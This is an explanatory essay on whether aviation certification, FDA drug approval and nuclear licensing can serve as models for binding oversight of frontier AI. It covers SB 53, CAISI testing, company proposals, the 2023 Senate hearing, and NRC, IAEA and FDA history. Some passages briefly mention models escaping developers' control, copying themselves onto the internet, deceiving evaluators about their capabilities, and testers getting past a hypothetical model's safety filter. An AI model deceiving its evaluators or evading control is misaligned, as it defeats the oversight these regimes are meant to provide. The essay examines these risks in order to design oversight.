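# Aviation, pharmaceutical and nuclear regulation as models for binding oversight of frontier AI

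## Disclosure, testing and permission: what the dispute is about

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "frontier model" for an AI system that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing ones. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The abilities that make such a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous virus. The companies themselves also worry about models slipping out of their developers' control.

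An aircraft maker may not sell a new design until an aviation authority has found that it meets the safety rules, and a drug company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted its trial evidence. Should a frontier model also have to pass an outside test before release? US law does not require it. The federal pre-release testing that the White House set up in June 2026 is voluntary, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. That same month Anthropic called for rules on the aviation model, and by September OpenAI was also asking for mandatory national rules. Much of the dispute arises because people who want required testing can have very different laws in mind.

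Lawmakers have to decide in advance which models a rule covers. In the United States they usually do this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. *California SB 53* (2025), a disclosure law in the AGORA collection of AI laws, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning towards the total. Compute measures only the scale of training, so developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. They give the model a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack or guiding a novice through laboratory work on a pathogen, and see how far it gets.

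### Four grades of rule

Suppose a developer wants to release a hypothetical model called Heron next month. In the developer's tests, people without laboratory training who used Heron did about as well as trained virologists on a set of virology planning tasks. The result is worrying, though it does not prove that any of the untrained participants could make a weapon. The developer has added a filter that blocks such requests, but its own testers have got past it a few times.

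Under a disclosure rule such as SB 53, the company tests its own model and decides whether to release it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. By the day it releases Heron, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The public would therefore learn of the virology result, except for anything the company may redact for security or trade secrets. California's Attorney General can sue a developer that withholds the report, misleads the public about the risk or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework itself, and a California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for it. Releasing Heron with a leaky filter is lawful if the framework allows it,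 and if it doesn't, the company can change the framework, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Compulsory outside testing means that someone other than the developer examines the model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, assigns this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. Its scientists could test Heron on virology with help from the national security agencies, try to break the filter, and recommend changes. The company would then decide whether to release the model, because CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them,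 but if CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release Heron without penalty. A critical markup by the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), concludes that how far this requirement binds developers depends on CAISI's capacity. But even a fully staffed CAISI could do no more than make the release embarrassing, although a company that ignored a published federal warning would be in a poor position if someone later sued over the harm.

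A power to stop or withdraw a model lets somebody outside the company overrule it. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) is the fullest company proposal of this kind. The developer would test Heron and would also have to engage an independent evaluator, which would have access to the model and the unredacted risk report and would publish its own view of the danger. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the filter on, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on the use of a model already on the market. Anthropic presents these as options for lawmakers, not as a finished design. Its chief executive, Amodei, is blunter in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he wants the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards "blocked or reversed". However, the framework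 does not expressly require the evaluator to finish before release, so Heron might already be in use when the bad review appeared.

The strictest grade is permission before release, known in the literature as approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines this as regulation under which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, unless a regulator explicitly approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. Its own scheme for AI closely follows aircraft certification. Heron's developer would have needed an authorisation before training began. During training, the regulator would have drawn up a list of requirements, presumably including one on biological weapons, and the company would have planned an experiment to meet each. Heron would have failed the biological weapons requirement, so the regulator would not have issued a deployment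 card, but the company could have repaired the filter and tried again.

A permission requirement and a power to stop models differ in what happens when the agency does not act. If the agency is too overworked to review Heron, the company can release it under a stopping power but not under a permission requirement. Requiring permission also puts the burden of proof on the company. However, the company might still keep using Heron internally, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main difficulties of enforcement.

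### What "binding" means, and what a licence is not

Amodei's essay urges governments to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation". Disclosure laws are already legally binding, and a developer that ignores SB 53 can end up in court, but SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own published commitments. In this debate, "binding" has come to mean enforceable safety requirements beyond disclosure, ranging from compulsory testing with no power to block a release to a full approval regime.

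The loose use of the word matters because two companies can both ask for binding rules and disagree about whether anyone could keep a model off the market. A news report, The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), applied the word to OpenAI's position in September 2026. OpenAI's own post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), called for "mandatory, capability-based" regulation and referred back to the June blueprint, under which CAISI cannot stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology calls Anthropic's position on stopping releases "sharply different".

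"Licensing" causes similar trouble. A licence attaches to a company or a person and permits an activity, and the authority can revoke it. A certificate attaches to a product. In aviation, a type certificate is the authority's finding that an aircraft design meets the safety rules. An audit examines a process to check whether the company did what it had committed to do. Illinois chose audits in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire independent third parties to check their compliance every year, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). If Heron's developer had followed its framework to the letter, such an auditor would have no breach to report, however easily testers beat the filter.

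The industry group TechNet complained that the Illinois law would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic's framework suggests licensing evaluators but not developers.

### Four questions for any comparison

Anyone who holds up aviation, drug or nuclear regulation as a model for AI owes an answer to each of these.

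1. *What exactly does the regime regulate?* It could be the company, the training run, the finished model or a particular use of it. Compute thresholds are a stand-in for danger, and the proposals differ: Anthropic would start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, but only for developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. It also expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. And models keep changing after release, so somebody has to decide when a new version of Heron counts as a new product.

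2. *Is there an agreed measure of "safe enough"?* SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but no figure fixes how probable is too probable. Anthropic's trigger, a "significant" risk, has no number either. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with a rule that prescribes a particular test protocol. They would begin mostly with principles under close supervision and move towards rules later, because the risks are poorly understood and change fast. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, add that auditors lack standard tools and metrics. If one attack in a thousand gets through Heron's filter, is that a pass?

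3. *Who tests, and who pays?* A company knows its model best and has the most to gain from a good result. A public laboratory needs money and scarce staff. A private evaluator that lives on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, and developers have a reason to go looking for the lenient ones. Anthropic's suggestions include a common industry fund to pay evaluators, public ratings of their rigour, and random assignment of the best-rated to developers in high-stakes cases.

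4. *Who can refuse, and who reviews the refusal?* In OpenAI's blueprint only the developer can hold a model back. Anthropic lists several checks on the agency. It might have to ask a court for every remedy, or it might have no right to act on its own assessment of risk, only on specified violations. That second check has a large consequence. If neither the company nor a qualified evaluator found Heron too dangerous, the agency could not stop it on safety grounds, even if its own scientists disagreed. Developers would get a fast appeal to a judge; the framework describes no matching appeal for people who think that the agency let a dangerous model through.

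### What an analogy can establish

The argument behind all these comparisons has a simple form. Aircraft and AI models are alike in some respects; certification served aviation well; so certification would serve AI well. How much support such reasoning gives varies enormously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes, at one extreme, engineers who predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes. Within limits the inference is as good as a proof, because equations of the same form govern both. At the other extreme an analogy shows only that a conclusion is minimally plausible. Darwin, in a letter that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thought that the likeness to domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to make it worth testing against the facts.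 (Some scholars dispute that this is how Darwin reasoned.)

No shared equations connect a language model with an airliner, so these comparisons are much closer to Darwin's end of the range. They also differ in purpose. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* separates analogies that explain something, suggest a possibility or support a belief. At the signing of the Illinois law, one of its sponsors, Representative Daniel Didech, recalled that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards rather than bans. That fairly explains the bill's spirit, but it gives no reason to prefer a yearly audit to a certificate. *Certified Safe* suggests a possibility by using the stages of aircraft certification as a template, which can be judged by whether the stages fit how companies train models. The step from "flying is safe" to "certify AI" uses the analogy to support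 a belief, and this requires two more premises. The first is that certification accounts for much of that safety, and not just better engines or the airlines' own fear of crashes. The second is that whatever made certification work is available for AI, and the four questions are a way of checking this.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that most uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be closely alike, although critics often dismiss such work because they differ so much. Researchers can draw concepts and warnings from nuclear history, use it to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and learn even from finding that a nuclear measure would fail for AI. Hatz accepts that copying a policy outright does require a close likeness.

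The choice of comparison also builds in assumptions about AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) observes that AI can be treated as a tool under product liability, as infrastructure under safety regulation or as an intermediary under the rules for online platforms, and that each view leaves out part of what the others capture. Comparing Heron to an aircraft treats it as a product with one maker, a fixed design and a clear release date. Amodei, who prefers the comparison with cars, aircraft and drugs, limits it to "the current stage" of progress. He thinks the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and that governments may then need harsher measures than he now proposes.

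## 2023: the nuclear comparison and the first calls for licences

On 16 May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) governs how companies build them and issues the licences. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "We've been calling for this," Altman answered, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), and he agreed that an agency should also be able to take the licence away. Earlier, Senator Dick Durbin had asked how any rules could reach developers abroad. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, as a precedent.

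The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material and reports what it finds, but cannot license or close facilities. "Nuclear-style" regulation of AI could therefore mean domestic licensing or international inspections, and OpenAI's leaders asked for both within a week.

### What OpenAI and others proposed

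Altman gave his fullest answer to Senator John Kennedy, who asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. He proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. Developers would thus need permission before release, which is the strictest kind of rule. Altman was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold, with incentives to comply. Under a registration requirement alone, the government would know that a model exists but nobody would have the power to refuse it, so the written proposal would allow a much weaker law than the one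 Altman described aloud.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that training compute would be the easiest way to set the threshold for a licence, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. The products then on sale would not have needed a licence. When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him, Altman said that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, and that such systems might take a long time to arrive.

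The other two witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for one and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, although she conceded under questioning that some tools might need a licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted models to pass a safety review before any wide release, as drugs do, and an agency that could recall them afterwards.

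Six days later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed international oversight in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA", an international authority that could inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing resources, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment. Companies could first follow its likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. Developers might also agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold.

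The founders also wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. This is a weakness in their argument, because an inspectorate that enforces a limit on growth also has to find hidden projects. They hoped that tracking chips and electricity would make finding them feasible.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July, made the most careful case for licences. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and capabilities spread fast. It discussed means of enforcement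 in order of severity, from voluntary certification to fines to licences.

*Frontier AI Regulation* also separates two licences that were conflated at the Senate hearing. A licence to deploy a model resembles drug approval. A licence to develop one would apply earlier, and could require the company to secure its models against theft and assess the risks before it starts a training run. The paper gives several reasons for wanting the earlier licence. Thieves may steal a model before its release, staff and paid testers use it before the public does, and a company may never release it, instead using it to develop inventions that it then sells. As precedents, the paper cites the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before test flights in the United States, and the American rules that require laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, vet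 their staff and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues were more hesitant about licensing than Altman had sounded. They thought licences would be justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if lighter rules looked inadequate. Licences for the models of 2023, they thought, could be excessive. Governments would first have to invest in standards and tests. A regulator without enough experts of its own would depend on the companies for its knowledge, which invites regulatory capture. Even an expert regulator could strengthen the firms already in the market. They did not say which agency should be the regulator.

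Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, later proposed a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models, as Lawfare reported. Congress did not enact it. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

### How the United States regulates reactors

The NRC exists because its predecessor had two conflicting jobs. Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and required the commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. The commission tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that it would hold back the industry's growth. The NRC's *History* calls this a difficult goal, especially in a new industry.

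On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the commission, and its two successors opened on 19 January 1975, according to the official historians Wellock and Boyle (2025). The NRC took over regulation. The other agency took over weapons production and the promotion of nuclear power, and soon became part of the Department of Energy, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. The NRC credits the separation with making oversight credible, but this is a self-assessment published on its own blog (NRC, 2014).

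Japan offers less biased evidence. Until the Fukushima disaster of 2011, its nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japanese governance before the accident encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) traces regulatory capture in many industries to a lack of organisational, financial and legal separation between regulators and the people who promote a technology. Such separation matters for AI because CAISI, the office that OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would put in charge of testing, belongs to the Commerce Department, which is responsible for promoting American business.

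Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. To apply for the construction permit, it submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design and how the plant would behave in an accident. NRC engineers review the report and send the company questions, an independent committee of experts also reviews it, and members of the public whom the plant would affect can contest the application at a hearing. Inspectors then monitor construction. Before the plant can start up, the company submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence, which lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a single combined licence before it builds, often for a design that the NRC has already certified. Before loading fuel, it must then show that the finished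 plant passes the inspections and tests listed in the licence.

The safety analysis focuses on design-basis accidents, which the plant must survive without a dangerous release of radiation. For one of these, the company must assume that the cooling system's largest pipe suddenly breaks and a piece of safety equipment fails at the same time, then calculate the consequences. It does not have to estimate how likely the break is. The calculation must show that emergency cooling would still keep the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C.

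Probabilistic risk assessment adds that estimate. Engineers map the chains of failures that could damage the reactor core, multiply the probabilities along each chain, and add up the results for all the chains they can think of. If, hypothetically, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails after one break in 1,000, that chain would damage the core once in a million years. NRC staff use one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation as a benchmark.

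Multiplying the probabilities of two failures works only if one failure does not make the other more likely. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled the cooling pumps and flooded most of the backup generators. Verma and Williams point out that engineers had chosen the height of the seawall and the position of the generators before construction began.

The NRC continues to inspect plants after licensing them. It stations resident inspectors, usually two or more, at each site. They walk through the control room, watch maintenance and read the operator's own fault reports. The NRC can fine the operator or order a shutdown.

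The most useful feature of nuclear regulation for AI may be how early it begins. A reactor can hurt people before it has sold any electricity, so the NRC regulates its construction as well as its daily operation. A frontier model could also do harm before release. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to help build the next ones, where no regulator can see them. A test shortly before release would be too late to catch this, but a resident inspector might see it happen.

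### The safety case

Marcus told the Senate that a developer should have to "make a safety case" to get a licence. The term comes from industries such as nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a specified setting. Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally asked whether a design followed specific rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to think through the safety of their own systems. With a safety case, the reviewer instead assumes that the system is unsafe, and the company has to argue otherwise.

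Heron, the hypothetical model with the leaky filter, can show the four parts.

- *Scope.* The case covers Heron as an online service, open to anyone with an account, with the filter switched on. If the developer wanted to publish the model for download, it would need a new case.
- *Objective.* In the illustration that Buhl and colleagues give, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million per year or higher.
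- *Argument.* Their sketch argues from inability: the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. Untrained people did as well as virologists with Heron's help, so its developer can hardly say this about biological weapons and would have to argue that the filter is good enough.
- *Evidence.* The developer would submit the results of attacks on the filter, including attacks by outsiders. Its own testers have already got through, so it would have to fix the filter or explain why those breaches do not matter.

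A developer that publishes a safety framework only has to show that it kept to its own thresholds, but one that makes a safety case must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough. The sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and the case expires when the model's capabilities exceed what the case covers.

The number in the objective is its weak point, because nobody has a method for showing that a language model's risk lies below one in ten million per year. Buhl and colleagues offer the figure only as an example. They say that the methods are at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. Even in the older industries, few studies have measured the effect of safety cases. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, though some engineers think they create false confidence.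 Verma and Williams doubt that a traditional safety case for an AI system could reach the certainty required for nuclear plants. For now, the best argument for safety cases in AI is that they let a reviewer see which steps of the reasoning are unsupported.

### How inspectors account for bomb material

The IAEA deals with a different danger, a government that secretly takes material from its civilian programme to build a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the agency check all their nuclear material. Safeguards work mainly through what Verma and Williams call "materials accountancy", which is bookkeeping for uranium and plutonium. A plant's operator declares its opening stock and everything that comes in or goes out. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, check seals and review camera recordings made since their last visit.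 Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the current stock.

Inspectors judge a shortfall against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment. The method is less reliable at very large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the possible error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there rely heavily on cameras and seals.

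If the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, which decides how to respond. OpenAI's imagined authority, named after the IAEA, could restrict deployment and would therefore have been much stronger. In 2023, critics attacked the IAEA's record. A Hudson Institute commentary argued that the IAEA model had already failed. Quartz recalled that North Korea left the agency in 1994, and that in 2019 the director general described inspectors struggling to keep up as budgets shrank. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, but inspectors had noticed as early as 1992 that its plutonium declaration did not add up. The accounting worked, but governments failed to respond effectively, and better inspectors could not have fixed that.

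AI has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The closest thing is a compute threshold such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high impact capabilities" that bring extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The plutonium figure is based on the physics of a chain reaction, whereas the compute threshold is a convention that a better algorithm can make obsolete.

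### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Many academics have tried to apply this history to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that draw explicitly on the nuclear domain to make recommendations about AI, found by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, and then following up references. The works fall into four groups.

Some authors study the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. They disagree about secrecy. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research quiet, with limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers cannot count on a long lead over their rivals to give them time to work on safety. Several authors also examine the Baruch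 Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one study, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Works on international strategy borrow from deterrence theory. Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival states could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure. Most scholars in this group still reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses.

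The third group designs international institutions. The IAEA comes up often here, but most authors who discuss it stress its limits as a model for AI, because AI software is hard to monitor, private companies build it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger. Many prefer to combine features of several existing bodies.

The newest group of works covers domestic safety rules, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. These works discuss reactor regulation alongside aviation, medicines and finance. They recommend that developers prove in advance that certain risks stay below fixed limits, that one outside body have clear oversight, and that companies report accidents and near misses. The optimism fits the difference between the NRC and the IAEA. A government can set up a domestic body like the NRC without its rivals' consent, but an IAEA for AI would need that consent.

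The selection of works probably makes the nuclear comparison look more useful than it is. Hatz left out texts that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and texts that make no recommendations for AI. These criteria would exclude many short, blunt dismissals. The review is good evidence that researchers get ideas from nuclear history, but it does not test whether any of the resulting proposals would work.

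### Copyable weights and visible chips

Plutonium is difficult to make, and materials accountancy can detect its theft because some of the stock is missing. The same method cannot detect the copying of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because the original stays in place. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The usual reply is to monitor the chips instead, because training at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes many of them. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typical for training. If a developer gets 40% of this in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴, one chip contributes roughly 10²¹ operations in a 30-day month (about 2.6 million seconds). Reaching the threshold in a month therefore takes about 10,000 chips. With cooling and networking, they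 would draw well over 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 100,000 chips.

The computing clusters that train frontier models are hard to hide from an electricity company, and few firms can supply the hardware. Altman mentioned the chip supply chain in the Senate, along with American power over the companies in it. A study by Mauricio Baker, which Hatz reviews, argues that inspectors could make verification no harder than what nuclear arms control has handled before, if they concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

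The estimate depends on its assumptions, however. A developer that can wait a year needs only about 800 chips, and doubling chip speed halves every figure. Chips also give off no radiation for a detector to pick up. Above all, a stolen or freely published model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train. Inspectors who count chips could therefore notice someone training a large new model, but they could do little about copies of an existing one. This strengthens Anderljung and colleagues' argument for requiring a licence to develop models, with security requirements that apply before a model exists.

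### Licensing without a probability of failure

Researchers have no accepted method for estimating how often a frontier model will help someone make a weapon or will evade its developer's control, whereas reactor engineers can use data from thousands of valves in service to estimate how often one sticks. Critics conclude that a regulator would have nothing to measure a model against.

The history of reactors is a partial answer to them. American regulators licensed commercial plants for well over a decade before the first full probabilistic risk assessment appeared in 1975. They relied on design-basis accidents and generous safety margins. An AI regulator could likewise list situations that a model must withstand and estimate the probabilities later. Altman described tests of this kind to Senator Kennedy.

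But reactor engineers could use known physics to calculate accurately how hot the fuel would get after a pipe break, even in conditions that nobody had tested. By contrast, an AI model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests may still comply with the next one if it is worded differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that some failures are hard to detect, such as a model deceiving its evaluators about what it can do.

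For deliberate misuse, nuclear security is a better guide than nuclear safety. The NRC specifies an attacker with a certain level of training, weapons and inside help, and the plant's guards must be able to stop that attacker in exercises. The plant does not have to calculate the probability of an armed attack. A regulator could similarly specify Heron's attacker, say a graduate biologist with a month to spare and a modest budget, and have such people try to break the filter. The result would be a clear pass or fail, without any estimate of how many such attackers exist. This approach would not help with a model that acts dangerously on its own, for which nobody can yet write a convincing list of design-basis accidents.

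### Did licensing make reactors unaffordable?

American reactors became much more expensive between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and utilities cancelled many of them. Opponents of licences for AI blame regulation and argue that licensing could do the same to AI projects. Their account of the rising costs is plausible, since regulators changed the rules while plants were under construction, and builders had to tear out finished work and pay more interest because of the delays.

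Economists and engineers have found a more mixed picture of the costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Costs rose sharply in the United States, above all for plants unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but rose more gently in several other countries and fell in South Korea. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and its builders repeated a few standard designs under one main utility. Critics of the study, including Jonathan Koomey, replied that its figures leave out interest during construction and so hide much of the cost of delays.

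Eash-Gates, Trancik and colleagues analysed costs item by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). More than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as the supervision of labour. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Labour productivity on recent projects was as low as one thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Regulation can itself create a need for supervision and paperwork, so these figures do not rule it out as a cause, but they make it unlikely that licensing was the only one.

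The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had the streamlined combined licence and were still finished about seven years late, at more than double the original cost estimate. A rule on aircraft impacts forced changes to the design of the reactor's outer shell. But the builders also started construction before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

Anderljung and colleagues want AI standards to change regularly. Such changes would be much cheaper for software than they were for half-built reactors, because a developer that fails a test can retrain a model or strengthen a filter in weeks. Licensing delays, however, would harm AI developers more. A frontier model held back for two years would no longer be at the frontier, whereas a reactor that opens two years late still has decades of work ahead of it.

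The American reactor industry also got something in return for accepting regulation. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry has to pay after an accident to the insurance available to it. Victims should get money quickly, but the cap does not reduce the damage beyond it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept certification. Altman did not ask for one in 2023, and told senators that companies should bear clear responsibility for harm. Copying the nuclear bargain as a whole would leave the public carrying the largest risks.

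The United States has meanwhile been loosening its nuclear regulation. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new tools to strengthen its workforce, lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors, and told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to overhaul its regulations by November 2026, and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Supporters expect cheaper reactors. The instruction to weigh benefits also partly restores the dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which Congress ended in 1974. Serious accidents are so rare that it may take decades to find out whether this makes reactors less safe.

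## 2024: the drug-approval comparison

In May 2023 Gary Marcus told the Senate that AI models should pass a safety review before any wide release, and he gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the US, as his example. AI models are more like drugs than reactors in that their effects can't be predicted from theory alone. Engineers can calculate how hot reactor fuel will get after a pipe breaks, but nobody can calculate what a new molecule will do in the human body, so the FDA depends on experiments. By the end of 2024 several research groups had examined whether the same method could work for frontier models. The most detailed analysis came from a political scientist who had written a history of the FDA, and he had serious doubts.

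### Two poisonings and two laws

The first federal drug law, of 1906, banned adulterated and mislabelled products but did not require companies to test anything. In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, that children would swallow. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweetish chemical related to antifreeze, and nobody checked whether the mixture was poisonous. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), a history of the episode in a medical journal. Federal inspectors could legally seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none.

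A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for years. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the deaths hastened its enactment in 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. According to the FDA, they could start selling the drug after 60 days if the agency did not object. The law therefore let the agency stop a drug, but a drug could also reach the market because a reviewer was too busy to object.

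In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that Europeans had been taking for years. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was thin and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. During the delay, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number at more than 10,000 worldwide. Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but about 20,000 Americans still took it because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs to use experimentally. The FDA links the drug to birth defects in 17 American children.

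In October 1962 Congress voted unanimously to tighten the law. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, so a lack of response from the agency no longer counted as approval. Companies had to obtain patients' consent to experiments, report serious side effects after sale, and prove that a drug works through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, a standard the FDA has kept refining since. Thalidomide was a failure of safety, but most of the later dispute over the law's cost concerns the requirement to prove effectiveness. For AI, the more useful precedent may be the 20,000 patients who took thalidomide before any release, because a rule that begins at release would also miss a developer's internal use of a new model.

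### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug in people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

Human drug trials usually have three phases. *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute of the FDA as a model for AI, gives typical sizes for each. In phase 1, researchers test the drug on fewer than 100 people over several months to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred people with the disease for as long as two years and monitor benefits and side effects. Phase 3 enrols up to 3,000 people and lasts one to four years. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

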